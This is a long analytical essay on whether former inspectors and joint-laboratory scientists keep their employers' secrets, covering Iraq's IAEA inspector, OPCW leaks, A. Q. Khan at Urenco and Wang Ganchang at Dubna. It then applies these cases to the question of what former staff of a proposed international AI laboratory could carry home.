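According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq also had a citizen among the agency's inspectors, a physicist named Abdul-Wahid Al-Saji. The article claims that through his service the Iraqis gradually learned how the agency worked, and that they used their full understanding of its inspection procedures to help their secret weapons programme.

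Those procedures were predictable. David Kay, who led several of the UN's nuclear inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, said in *Interview with David Kay* (Sutterlin, 2000) that a typical IAEA inspection "is never a surprise". Al-Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, housed both declared and secret work. Iraqi escorts led inspectors there along fixed paths from which they could not see the secret buildings, and the centre's staff rehearsed answers to likely questions for days beforehand. The agency learned of many of the buildings only when it received aerial photographs after the war.

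Anyone planning such a route would want to know what inspectors must check, what they may ask to see and how hard they will argue when an escort refuses. Experienced inspectors know all this, even if they never take a document home.

The timing of inspections was just as useful to know. In 1990 Iraq held about 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that it had bought from Russia and France for research reactors, and the IAEA checked this stock regularly. Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert it after a routine inspection that November and turn it into metal for a bomb by the following April, but the Gulf War stopped them. The plan depended on predicting when the inspectors would come and what they would count.

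None of this proves that Al-Saji told his government anything secret. The article appears to rely on Hamza for its account of what Iraq learned from the agency, and Hamza was not consistently reliable. Albright and O'Neill (1999), in *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, found much of value in a report he drafted for them but judged it "deficient in several ways". They also found inconsistencies in his interviews with them that he did not resolve. In 2001 he still insisted that Iraq had a hidden bomb project, a claim that later proved false.

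The article is also inconsistent. It claims Iraq built nothing underground because its officials had learned how well satellites could detect such sites, but it quotes Kay listing underground facilities among Iraq's methods of concealment.

Iraq had other ways to learn. Its officials could watch IAEA inspectors at work in Iraq. During the Iran-Iraq War, the United States gave Iraq satellite intelligence, from which it could infer what American satellites could see. Richter also published his criticisms in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 1981. His *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* described the advance notice that inspectors had to give and the limits on their authority. Within a year or so, Iraq was exploring the enrichment method that became the centre of its secret programme. Al-Saji's experience may have saved his government some guesswork, but nobody has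 shown how much.

It is also unclear whether Al-Saji broke his promise of secrecy. The IAEA's staff regulation 1.06 forbids former officials to communicate unpublished information, but many of the inspection rules are in model agreements that the agency publishes. He probably disclosed something unpublished if he told colleagues that inspectors never asked to see a certain kind of building. But if he planned the escorts' route himself and explained nothing, he only used what he knew for the state's benefit, which the regulation probably does not forbid.

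A leak of this kind may also go unreported because it harms the organisation without exposing any inspected state's secrets. The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex lets the Director-General classify information as confidential if its disclosure could damage the "mechanisms for implementation" of the convention, even if no state has asked for protection. But someone in the secretariat must still notice that an inspected state has become unusually well prepared.

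Once the organisation notices, it can change its methods, a remedy that the owner of a stolen design lacks. Kay realised on his first mission in 1991 that a day's notice gave the Iraqis time to move equipment or find a reason to refuse access. When they asked where his team would go next, he said it was going "toward" a base it had already visited, which left the destination open. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) describes how later UN teams took roundabout routes so that their escorts would not know the target until the last moment. These changes made knowledge of the old routine much less useful. But the UN could impose surprise inspections because Iraq had lost a war. An inspectorate that works under negotiated agreements usually needs its members' consent to change the rules.

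Governments opposed to Iraq also had their own people on the inspection teams. Tucker reports that hundreds of experts served in Iraq for two weeks or more at a time, many on loan from national defence laboratories. The UN told them not to take instructions from any government. Tucker, a former inspector, thought that national interests still influenced many of them, perhaps unconsciously. An expert on loan returns to the same job and the same manager, who will naturally ask about the trip. Hamza claimed that the United States "more or less" used the inspections to gather information. His claim does not prove this, but lending experts in this way made the suspicion hard to dispel.

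### Russia and the Swiss laboratory report

A member state can also obtain an organisation's secrets without a former official's help. In 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted at a news conference from a confidential report by the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland. The laboratory had analysed samples for the OPCW after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Russia had obtained the document secretly, according to al-bab. Russian agents had also spied on the laboratory and tried to hack the OPCW's wireless network.

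al-bab calls this an open breach of the confidentiality rules, and it plainly defeated their purpose. The wording of the annex is less helpful. Under paragraph 4, a state must respect the classification of information that "it receives from the Organization". A state that steals a report, or gets it from a sympathetic insider, can argue that it received nothing from the OPCW. A ministry that questions a returned inspector could make the same argument. The better answer is that the members cannot have meant to protect information they receive properly while leaving each other free to publish what they steal, but that answer relies on the treaty's purpose more than its text.

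Very little followed. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, told the Executive Council, apparently with this affair in mind, that public arguments with member states were not in the organisation's interest. His position was understandable, because if a minister quotes a few lines of a secret report, the OPCW can correct the impression only by releasing more of it, which its own rules restrict. The state that breaks secrecy can therefore choose which lines the public hears. The Confidentiality Commission could have mediated but could not have imposed a decision on Russia.

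In 2019 Russia used lawful means to draw the OPCW into a public argument over its final report on Douma. Russia wrote a critique of the report and asked for the critique to become an official document of the Executive Council. The OPCW then had to publish it, and also published a detailed reply.

Russia may also have benefited from the leak of Ian Henderson's assessment of the gas cylinders at Douma. It sent the OPCW a letter on 26 April 2019, 17 days before the assessment appeared online. al-bab compares the two texts and finds similar arguments and some sentences that differ only slightly in wording. This suggests somebody had shown Russia the assessment, but it does not show who.

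In January 2020 Russia convened an informal meeting of Security Council members, at which Henderson spoke by video at China's invitation. Russia later attached his fuller written statement to a letter to the UN, which made it part of the official record. Henderson, who is South African, insisted that he had no part in the political debate. At a second meeting, in September, he asked delegates not to describe him as part of anyone's disinformation campaign. His case shows that a foreign government may have the most to gain from a former official's account. That government can give him an audience, though it may have no power to protect him from prosecution at home.

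### When the home state protects or punishes its citizen

If a former inspector has disclosed secrets to her own government, that government has a reason to protect her. Under paragraph 21 of the OPCW's annex, members must help with an investigation only as far as possible. If the home state says its law contains no suitable offence, the OPCW may not be able to tell whether that is the real reason.

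The organisation could test the home state's good faith by asking for help that requires no new law. For example, a ministry can search its own files for a note of the conversation, or ask its employee to meet an investigator. If the state refuses that as well, other members may conclude that it is acting in bad faith, but they still cannot make it prosecute.

The IAEA's Statute contains no duty to help investigate a former official. The General Conference can suspend a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it, but only on the Board of Governors' recommendation and by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Protecting one former inspector would hardly count as persistent violation. The Board always includes the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, so if one of them had benefited from the leak, it would help decide whether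 to recommend its own suspension.

Governments may also punish a returning official for having done her job properly. Suppose an inspector signs a report that finds undeclared nuclear material in a country allied with her own, and prosecutors charge her with betraying the national interest when she goes home. She signed the report in her official capacity, so functional immunity should protect her even though she has left the agency. Article XV of the Statute promises staff the immunities they need for the "independent exercise" of their functions, but it leaves the details to separate agreements with the members. Her protection at home therefore depends on which agreement her state has accepted and on any exceptions it has made for its own citizens.

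The Director General can refuse to waive her immunity. If the court tries her anyway, other members can argue that the home state has broken the Statute, and under Article XVII, unresolved disputes about the Statute go to the International Court of Justice. The agency cannot bring such a case because only states can be parties before that court. The Board or the General Conference may instead ask for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly has authorised the request. An opinion would put pressure on the home state, but it could take a long time, during which she might be in prison.

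Immunity does not protect a former inspector from penalties imposed outside the courts. A ministry can refuse to employ her or quietly block her promotion at a state university. Inspectors who expect to return to a country that might do this know the risk, so it can affect their work years before they leave the organisation.

The same pressure puts secrets at risk, because a former inspector who faces prison or unemployment may have nothing to offer her government except what she learned abroad.

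### Can a state order its citizen to talk?

Only the individual and the organisation are parties to a secrecy agreement, so if a former inspector obeys her home state's order to describe a foreign plant, she breaks the agreement but the state does not.

The state may still be in breach of a treaty if it compels its citizen to disclose confidential information. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, it accepted a rule that former staff must not disclose such information to unauthorised persons. No paragraph expressly forbids a state to make its citizen break that rule. But states must perform their treaties in good faith, and a state does not do so if it accepts a rule and then compels people to violate it. It would also struggle to rely on the words "to the extent possible" in paragraph 21, since it created the obstacle itself. Under the general law of treaties, it could not use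 its own legislation to justify the breach.

The case against an IAEA member is weaker. The Statute requires members to fulfil their obligations in good faith, but the most relevant obligation is the promise not to influence staff "in the discharge of their duties", and a former inspector has no duties left to discharge. Other members would have to argue that states can't respect the international character of an inspector's job if they demand its secrets as soon as the job ends. That is a reasonable reading of Article VII.F, but it goes beyond the text.

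These arguments would give the former inspector little protection at home. A national judge would normally apply a national statute even if it conflicted with her contract with a foreign employer. Immunity might not help either, because it would cover only her official acts, and neither answering a ministry's questions two years after leaving nor refusing to answer them is an official act. She could argue that by staying silent she is still carrying out an official duty, because the organisation imposed that duty while she served. The organisation would presumably support this argument, but her government has good reason to reject it.

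A government can also compel people without a statute. Hamza was working in the United States when Iraq summoned him home in 1970. According to Pipes, refusing would have exposed his family to punishment. He returned and joined the nuclear programme two years later. A secrecy agreement with a distant organisation would have mattered little to him compared with that threat.

If a former OPCW staff member discloses confidential information under pressure from her home government, she still breaches the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, although the coercion should count strongly in her favour when the Director-General assesses how serious the breach was. But she would have to tell the OPCW about the coercion, and the government that forced her to talk may treat that as a crime too.

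### What survives if the state withdraws

A home state that no longer wants to cooperate can leave the treaty under that treaty's own withdrawal clause. If the clause does not set out the effects of withdrawal, Article 70 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies. The state then no longer has to perform the treaty, but its withdrawal does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that arose from carrying out the treaty beforehand.

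Article XVI of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The article preserves duties under other rules of international law, in particular the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. It does not mention the confidentiality annex, and it is hard to find a rule outside the convention that would require a former member to help the OPCW investigate a leak.

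Suppose an inspector leaves the OPCW in January 2024 and her home state's withdrawal takes effect in January 2026. Her secrecy agreement runs until January 2029.

| | She briefs her ministry in 2025 | She briefs her ministry in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own promise | Broken | Broken |
| Home state's duty to cooperate | Applied until January 2026 | None |
| Home state's responsibility | Continues for any breach before withdrawal | None under the convention |

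The difficult case is a briefing that takes place in 2025, before the state withdraws, and that the OPCW discovers only in 2027, after the state has left. The OPCW could argue that the duty to cooperate arose at the time of the leak and so survives withdrawal. The state would reply that answering a request for help in 2027 is further performance of the treaty, from which Article 70 has released it. The state has the stronger argument, since nobody asked for its help while it was a member. If it had ignored a request in 2025, it would still be responsible for failing to cooperate then.

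Classified reports that the OPCW sent to a ministry years before withdrawal raise a similar problem. One argument is that the OPCW sent each report on condition that the state kept it secret, and that this condition is a legal situation created before withdrawal, so it survives. The opposing argument is that protecting the reports is a continuing performance, which the state no longer owes. The first view is more sensible, because otherwise a state could publish every confidential report in its archive 90 days after giving notice. But Article 70 does not settle the matter, so a cautious drafter would not rely on it.

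Leaving the IAEA is easier. Its Statute lets a member withdraw at any time by written notice, with no waiting period and no need to give a reason. The list of obligations that survive withdrawal covers contractual obligations for agency projects and the member's budget contribution for that year, but not secrecy. The Vienna Convention does not apply retroactively to the Statute, which dates from 1956, so Article 70 can apply here only as far as it reflects customary law. The list probably does not cancel responsibility for earlier breaches, but it makes it hard to argue that any duty to respect the agency's secrets continues after withdrawal.

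The individual's position hardly changes in either case. She made her promise to the organisation, which still exists, and neither her secrecy agreement nor the staff regulations make it depend on her government's membership. The OPCW could still censure her in 2027 and withhold any money it owed her. She should also keep her immunity for inspections she carried out before the withdrawal, because Article 70 preserves legal situations of this kind. But the Director-General would need permission from the OPCW's member states to ask her government to question or try her, and that government would no longer owe the organisation any help.

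## What have scientists taken home from joint laboratories?

Unlike inspectors, who mostly see secrets that belong to somebody else, researchers at a joint laboratory create secrets themselves. They build their skills through the same work that produces the confidential results, so it is hard to say which part of their knowledge belongs to the laboratory.

Two scientists took very different knowledge home from joint projects, and each then worked for his country's nuclear weapons programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked on secret machines for enriching uranium at a Dutch laboratory before leaving in 1975. Wang Ganchang, a Chinese physicist, studied subatomic particles at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, in the Soviet Union, before leaving in 1960.

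### The secrecy rules at Urenco

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed at Almelo on 4 March 1970 to jointly develop the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The agreement led to the joint company Urenco. The British government published the treaty through Her Majesty's Stationery Office as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971).

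Besides dealing with secrecy, the treaty gives the joint company, Urenco, all industrial rights arising from the joint research programme, including rights in know-how. An engineer who worked out a better way to balance a rotor would still know how to do it, even though Urenco owned the method.

Each state had to protect the shared material as it protected its own secrets of the same grade, and no less strictly than a common minimum. A Joint Committee, with one representative from each state, had to agree unanimously before information could leave the three countries. Article IV also barred the three governments from making any use of transferred information outside the collaboration. This ban is broader than the inspectorates' staff regulations, which forbid use only for private advantage. But it binds governments, and the treaty has no clause on employees' duties after they leave, so any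 such duty had to come from national law or an employment contract.

The treaty is clearer about withdrawal than the Chemical Weapons Convention or the IAEA's Statute. Under Article XVII, the security rules continue to apply until the states agree on new arrangements for protecting the secrets.

The Almelo treaty's rule on prosecution is narrower than Euratom's Article 194, which obliges a member to prosecute at another's request. Investigating and prosecuting a leak is solely a matter for the state where it happened. The other two states may send that state information, and must be told whether it brought a case and how the case ended. The clause does not deal with leaks outside all three countries.

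### How Khan got access

In May 1972 Khan joined the Physical Dynamic Research Laboratory (FDO), a private Amsterdam firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He was never an international official. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), his job was to strengthen the centrifuge's metal components, and he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of joining. He had no official clearance for the plant, but his employers let him go there many times.

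*The Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British archive file, gives two conflicting accounts of Khan's clearance. According to one passage in the file, he was allowed to see nothing above "restricted", the lowest of the treaty's four grades, and received secret papers through a misunderstanding. According to another, he was cleared up to "secret". Either way, all three governments should have approved his access, because he was a citizen of a fourth country. A security officer who failed to tell the joint body about him had to retire.

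Late in 1974 Khan spent 16 days translating papers on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, into Dutch. Laufer reports that nobody supervised him. FDO also let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. Witnesses saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area.

The British file contains no sign that Khan took the job to spy. India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974, and that September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. If his loyalties changed then, a background check in 1972 could not have predicted it. The checks were in any case meant to test whether a person could be trusted with classified papers. Officials assumed that anyone who passed could also safely be shown technology that might help another country build a bomb.

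Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, became suspicious of Khan before the managers acted. In mid-1975 Khan asked Veerman to come to his house and photograph centrifuge drawings. Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year, and called again when nothing seemed to happen. The Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) accepts in its memo *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) that he made the calls, but could not establish whether he named Khan. In October FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work. Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December and did not return to his job.

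### Documents, skill and purchased parts

Laufer writes that Khan left with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. But the Dutch government's inquiry, as quoted by the Dutch history website Kernenergie in Nederland, could not prove that he had deliberately taken secret data or given them to a foreign power. The inquiry did find it plausible that Pakistan had acquired sensitive knowledge through him, and that this had saved considerable time in setting up a trial enrichment plant. The version of the inquiry's report that parliament received left out an official finding that Khan had obtained parts of the technology for the 4M, a very advanced centrifuge. Khan denied passing on the documents he had taken home.

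The machines that Pakistan built are better evidence than the inquiry had. According to Laufer, Khan's laboratory had working prototypes of the P-1, adapted from the German G-1, in 1978. The faster P-2, adapted from the G-2, followed in the mid-1980s. Khan could in principle have remembered the designs, but he more likely had drawings, because a P-2 contains about 100 parts and it is hard to believe that anyone could remember all their exact dimensions for a decade.

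Khan needed more than drawings and memory. From Pakistan, he asked Urenco staff and contractors for more centrifuge information, sometimes through intermediaries. In mid-1977, about 18 months after he left, he wrote to Veerman asking for photographs of material that was a state secret. By then he had run his own enrichment laboratory for a year. The requests suggest that neither his experience nor his colleagues at home could fill the gaps.

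His skill is the hardest contribution to measure, because no inquiry could list what he knew as it could list missing papers. He had a doctorate in metallurgy before he joined FDO, and more than three years of work on centrifuge components must have taught him which problems were serious and what a good part looked like.

Pakistan got much of the rest from commercial suppliers. It began buying components in August 1975, while Khan was still at FDO. That month, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium asked a Dutch company for inverters, devices that control the centrifuge's motors. Pakistan also obtained 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges, and Khan visited the tube factory himself. He could travel to the Netherlands until 1979, when the seriousness of what he had done became clear.

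Khan's knowledge of suppliers falls somewhere between a document and a skill. Company names and addresses are in the telephone book, but it is valuable to know which company, out of hundreds, can make a part to the standard a centrifuge needs. Some of his contacts had nothing to do with Urenco. *Key Khan network middleman convicted*, by the Dutch anti-arms-trade group Stop Wapenhandel, reports that Khan met Henk Slebos, later one of his suppliers, when both were studying metallurgy in Delft.

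| What reached Pakistan | Main route | Could a secrecy duty cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge designs | Copied blueprints and translated papers | Yes, whether on paper or remembered |
| Skill with metal components | Khan's studies and his work at FDO | Hardly, since any job in metallurgy would draw on it |
| Knowledge of suppliers | A list of companies, and old friendships | The list perhaps, the friendships no |
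| Tubes and inverters | Purchases from European companies | No, this is a matter for export controls |

Pakistan first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, less than 28 months after Khan left the Netherlands. Those months cannot be divided among the three contributions, because each depended on the others. The tubes and knowledge of the design, for example, were useless without each other. If Khan had kept every secret but still gone home to run the laboratory, Pakistan would probably have needed longer. The evidence does not support a stronger claim than the Dutch inquiry's phrase about saved time.

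The three governments permanently lost control of the information, which spread to buyers who had never promised Urenco anything. From 1987 Khan's laboratory published technical papers on centrifuges, with details that the United States and European countries would normally classify. Khan also sold centrifuges and components to Iran and Libya, according to Laufer. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported that Dutch officials acknowledged in 2004 that enrichment technology had apparently reached Libya and North Korea.

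### A conviction that did not last

Dutch prosecutors decided to bring Khan to court in February 1981, more than five years after he left. They did not issue an arrest warrant, because they saw no chance of extraditing him. On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison.

Accounts of the charge against Khan differ. The Rijksarchiefinspectie, the Dutch archive inspectorate, reports in *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005) that prosecutors accused him of taking secret data. Kernenergie in Nederland describes the offence as an attempt to obtain secret data. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel says the trial concerned two letters in which he asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components. A parliamentary paper from the Tweede Kamer (1981), the Dutch lower house, also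 mentions suspected acts aimed at obtaining secrets.

The narrower versions are more convincing. The prosecutors could not obtain the papers in Pakistan, but they had access to the letters because Veerman had given the originals to the Dutch security service in July 1979. If the charge did rest on the letters, the court punished Khan for asking for more secrets, not for using or revealing those he already had. The full file might settle the question, but the inspectorate could find only the judgment and the appeal ruling, and could not establish whether someone had destroyed the rest.

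Khan appealed, and on 28 March 1985 the appeal court declared the summons void, which annulled the conviction. It was unclear whether he had ever received the summons. The court did not find him innocent, so the prosecutors could have started again, but they chose not to. The inspectorate dates their decision to August 1985, while Kernenergie in Nederland dates it to June 1986. According to Laufer, they made it because nobody could serve a summons on Khan in Pakistan or recover the documents he had taken there. Kernenergie in Nederland reports that the prosecutors thought too much time had passed.

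There may have been a political reason too. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports that Ruud Lubbers, the minister of economic affairs in 1975 and later prime minister, said on Dutch radio that American intelligence had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him. If Lubbers was right, the host state had the evidence and could have detained Khan in 1975, but chose not to act. Britain and Germany owned the secrets as much as the Netherlands did, but the treaty gave them no right to take over the case.

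Dutch prosecutions of people who stayed in the country were more successful, though the results were mixed. On 2 July 1985, about three months after Khan's conviction was overturned, a court sentenced Slebos to 12 months in prison for illegal exports and for helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. Courts had acquitted FDO and another company, Van Doorne's Transmissie, the previous autumn. The Netherlands also declared Khan an unwelcome person and expelled him in December 1988, but it allowed him in at least three times on humanitarian grounds.

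Veerman fared worse than the companies. He showed Khan's 1977 letter to FDO's management and later told the security service that a director had repeatedly asked him to hand it over and had said it would be better to burn it than let it reach the police. FDO applied to dismiss him that October, and he lost his job in July 1978. The national ombudsman found in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the security service, but the Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that his reports were the reason. Without Veerman, the prosecutors might have had no case, and a laboratory that treats a witness this way will have difficulty finding another.

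Khan's case is weaker evidence about post-service duties than it looks. Like Ian Henderson at the OPCW, he did much of the damage while still employed, by copying papers he should not have seen. Better access control could have prevented that. After he left, he wrote the letters from Pakistan and spent years building centrifuges, and the secrecy rules did not restrain him at all. But he had his own laboratory and a government that wanted the information, so his case does not show how an ordinary researcher would behave.

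The consortium reacted mainly by tightening its procedures. In March 1980 a British minister told the House of Lords that the partners had reviewed their security rules and strengthened how they applied them (Hansard, 1980). He added that specially designed centrifuge equipment needed an export licence for every destination. A later agreement on centrifuge technology, published by the UK government, defines classified information as information "in any form", including what somebody could learn from the equipment itself.

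### Physicists who came home from Dubna

There was much less to steal at Dubna. Chinese scientists worked at the institute between 1956 and 1965, and *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)* (Liu, Wang and Zhemchugov, 2021) ties their work closely to relations between China and the Soviet Union. The scientists could use advanced equipment and worked within an international organisation.

Wang Ganchang worked at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) from 1956 to 1960 and became a vice-director in 1959, according to the institute. He helped build a propane bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which fast particles leave visible trails. In 1960 his group discovered the antisigma-minus hyperon, a short-lived particle of antimatter. Such a discovery is of no use in designing a bomb, and physicists gain credit for it by publishing it.

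Wang Ganchang left the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) on 22 December 1960 and reached China two days later, according to JINR's *New tradition and new prospects*. China began testing nuclear weapons in 1964. The historian Zuoyue Wang includes Wang Ganchang in his study of how Chinese physicists came to join the weapons programme, and stresses their nationalism.

Wang Ganchang came home from Dubna with experience of designing detectors, running large experiments and leading a research group. A secrecy duty like the OPCW's or the IAEA's would not have covered this experience, because knowing how to run an experiment is not a piece of information that he could have disclosed or withheld. The Soviet Union could have limited what he learned by keeping him out of the institute or giving him less to do there, but it could not take back what he had already learned. Trying to do so would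 also have made little sense, because a state joins such an institute partly to train its scientists.

Dubna's contribution to China's weapons programme is easily overstated, because the programme also relied on scientists who had trained earlier in the West. Zuoyue Wang points out that China's leaders had to overcome their mistrust of these scientists. No evidence shows how much Wang Ganchang learned in his four years at Dubna and how much he already knew. His career does show that a scientist can be valuable to a weapons programme soon after leaving a joint laboratory, without having broken any secrecy rule there.

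In 1978 he became head of the China Institute of Atomic Energy, and JINR credits him with training many of China's nuclear physicists. A researcher can teach students to do research, whereas Iraq's former IAEA inspector could at most tell his colleagues how inspections worked.

### How much skill can one person carry?

Sociologists call skill of this kind tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that distinguishes it from explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be, so it is hard to transfer without the person who has it.

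MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They drew on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and on designers' recollections. In an article for The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, because designing the weapon would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

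They concluded that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If design work stopped and the old designers trained no successors, the papers would survive but some of the skill would be lost. A country that started again would have to reinvent part of the craft. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) builds on this idea by treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament hard to reverse.

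American weapons laboratories had a milder form of the problem when they stopped nuclear testing. They kept their records and many of their staff, but had to train newcomers on devices that nobody could test. Gusterson (2005) describes how even a decision to use a new glue in an ageing weapon could alarm a design team. If skill fades inside an institution that is trying to preserve it, a lone researcher who goes home to different work will probably lose much of it too.

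The argument also suggests that one person carries only a fraction of a laboratory's knowledge. In a project with thousands of staff, each person understands a small part well and relies on colleagues for the rest. Khan knew about metal components and had read about whole machines, but still had to write to former colleagues for details.

Designers' recollections are not neutral evidence, since designers whose craft is in danger of disappearing have reason to stress how hard it is to replace. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, questions how essential tacit knowledge is. His incomplete list of what a new nuclear state needs also includes fissile material, processing plants, computing power, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A country without these would gain little from even a highly skilled returning expert.

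Pakistan's speed is also some evidence against a strong version of the theory. It enriched uranium within 28 months of Khan's return, although most of its staff had presumably never worked on a Urenco centrifuge. Purchased parts may explain some of this, since a buyer of finished steel tubes does not need to learn how to make them. Pakistan's success also does not refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, because they were writing about weapons design, not uranium enrichment.

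A copied drawing stays accurate for as long as it is kept, though the machine it shows may go out of date. Khan read about the G-2 in 1974, and his laboratory was building a version of it about ten years later. Skill, by contrast, lasts only if people use it. Wang Ganchang kept his in use by continuing to run physics laboratories, and he taught it to students who had no obligation to Dubna.

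## What would a joint AI laboratory need its former staff to keep secret?

A joint AI laboratory would probably have to publish some of its work, as Dubna's physicists did with their discoveries, and classify some, as Urenco's partners did with their centrifuge designs. How much its former staff would have to keep secret depends on what the laboratory is for, and the main proposals differ on that.

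### The main proposals

Some proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is a blueprint for such a laboratory, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. According to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*, the plan seeks €30–35 billion to expand computing power and includes hubs to attract researchers and several levels of security. The laboratory would study a broad range of subjects instead of competing directly with AI companies. It could also gather evidence on when legislators need to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

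A researcher at a joint AI laboratory might publish freely on one project and handle secrets on the next. The UN's rule against revealing any unpublished information would be too broad, because after returning home she could hardly discuss her published work without mentioning something she had left out of the paper. The laboratory would do better to mark particular projects as secret.

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be much more closed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any mental work people do. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed making it the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. *Taking control* (2023) lists its security measures: closed-off facilities, an isolated network, clearances, regular tests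 for weaknesses and strict rules on access. MAGIC would hire researchers from around the world, so many of them would eventually go home to countries where the moratorium had stopped work like theirs.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues for a more commercial model, based on Intelsat, the organisation that several countries founded to own a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops the idea in detail and includes a draft treaty. It is presented as work in progress, with many specifics expected to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would have 52% of the votes. Other countries, including China, could join later, and all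 members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

The plan includes special protection for weights, the numbers set by training that make up an AI model. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part. Nobody could then decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed.

The security measures listed in *Taking control* and in Forethought's summary of its 2026 plan include no rule for staff who leave. In the online discussion of the 2025 report *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one reader thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop technology spreading from a multilateral project. The reader said this alone might make such a project undesirable, and noted that the report left the subject to future work.

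Forethought's plan would also make it harder to bind researchers through staff regulations. The project would contract AI development out to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its researchers would then be company employees, as Khan was at FDO, so rules for international officials would not apply to them unless their contracts included those rules.

The plan also gives member states a reason to call researchers home. Forethought suggests that other countries could press the United States to join by threatening to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. A member that later fell out with the project could make the same threat, and any researchers it recalled would leave with up-to-date knowledge.

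### What a researcher takes home

Suppose a researcher spends four years training large models at the laboratory and then joins a government AI institute in her own country. The table applies to her case secrecy wording like that in the staff regulations of the UN, the OPCW and the IAEA.

| What she knows | Can she carry it in her head? | Does the wording cover it? | Could the laboratory detect a breach? |
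|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and data | No, apart from fragments | Yes | Often, because copying can leave records |
| Written training recipes | The most important choices, yes | Yes, if she passes them on | Perhaps if she copied the document, hardly if she remembered it |
| Results of failed experiments | Yes | If she tells someone; doubtful if she only avoids the same mistake | Very unlikely |
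| General methods | Yes | Only while they are unpublished | Unlikely, because others may find the same method |
| Judgement about what to try | Yes | No | No |

Nobody can memorise the weights, the numbers that make up a large model. An Alibaba model listed in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has 235 billion of them. Someone who learned one every second without sleeping would need more than 7,000 years. To give her institute the weights, the researcher would have to copy them, and a laboratory can make that difficult by isolating its network. Splitting the encrypted weights among governments would make it harder still. But neither precaution stops her from taking home what she remembers.

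A training recipe is the set of choices that turns raw data into a model: which data to use and in what proportions, how large to make the model, and how to change the settings during training. The full recipe may be long, but an expert could remember the few choices that depart from common practice, which are the ones a rival would want. The OPCW's definition of information includes what a person retains, so a similar rule would cover a remembered recipe as well as a copied one. To prove that a returning researcher had passed the recipe to her home institute from memory, the laboratory would need to see the institute's own recipe, which the institute would presumably keep secret too.

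The results of failed experiments are easier to remember than recipes and may be as valuable. Forethought wants its project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A national institute could not afford to repeat such a run just to learn that an idea fails at that size, and a cheaper test might mislead it if the idea works well in small models. The researcher can pass on the result in one sentence. Like the chemist with her two reactor layouts, she can also use it without telling anyone, by not proposing the experiment.

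A general method, such as a new way to arrange the parts of a model, may also be simple enough to describe in a sentence. If a university publishes a method that the laboratory had already discovered, the researcher may discuss the published method but may not reveal that the laboratory uses it or how well it worked there. Those details could be valuable because they would help her institute choose which of the hundreds of published ideas to try seriously.

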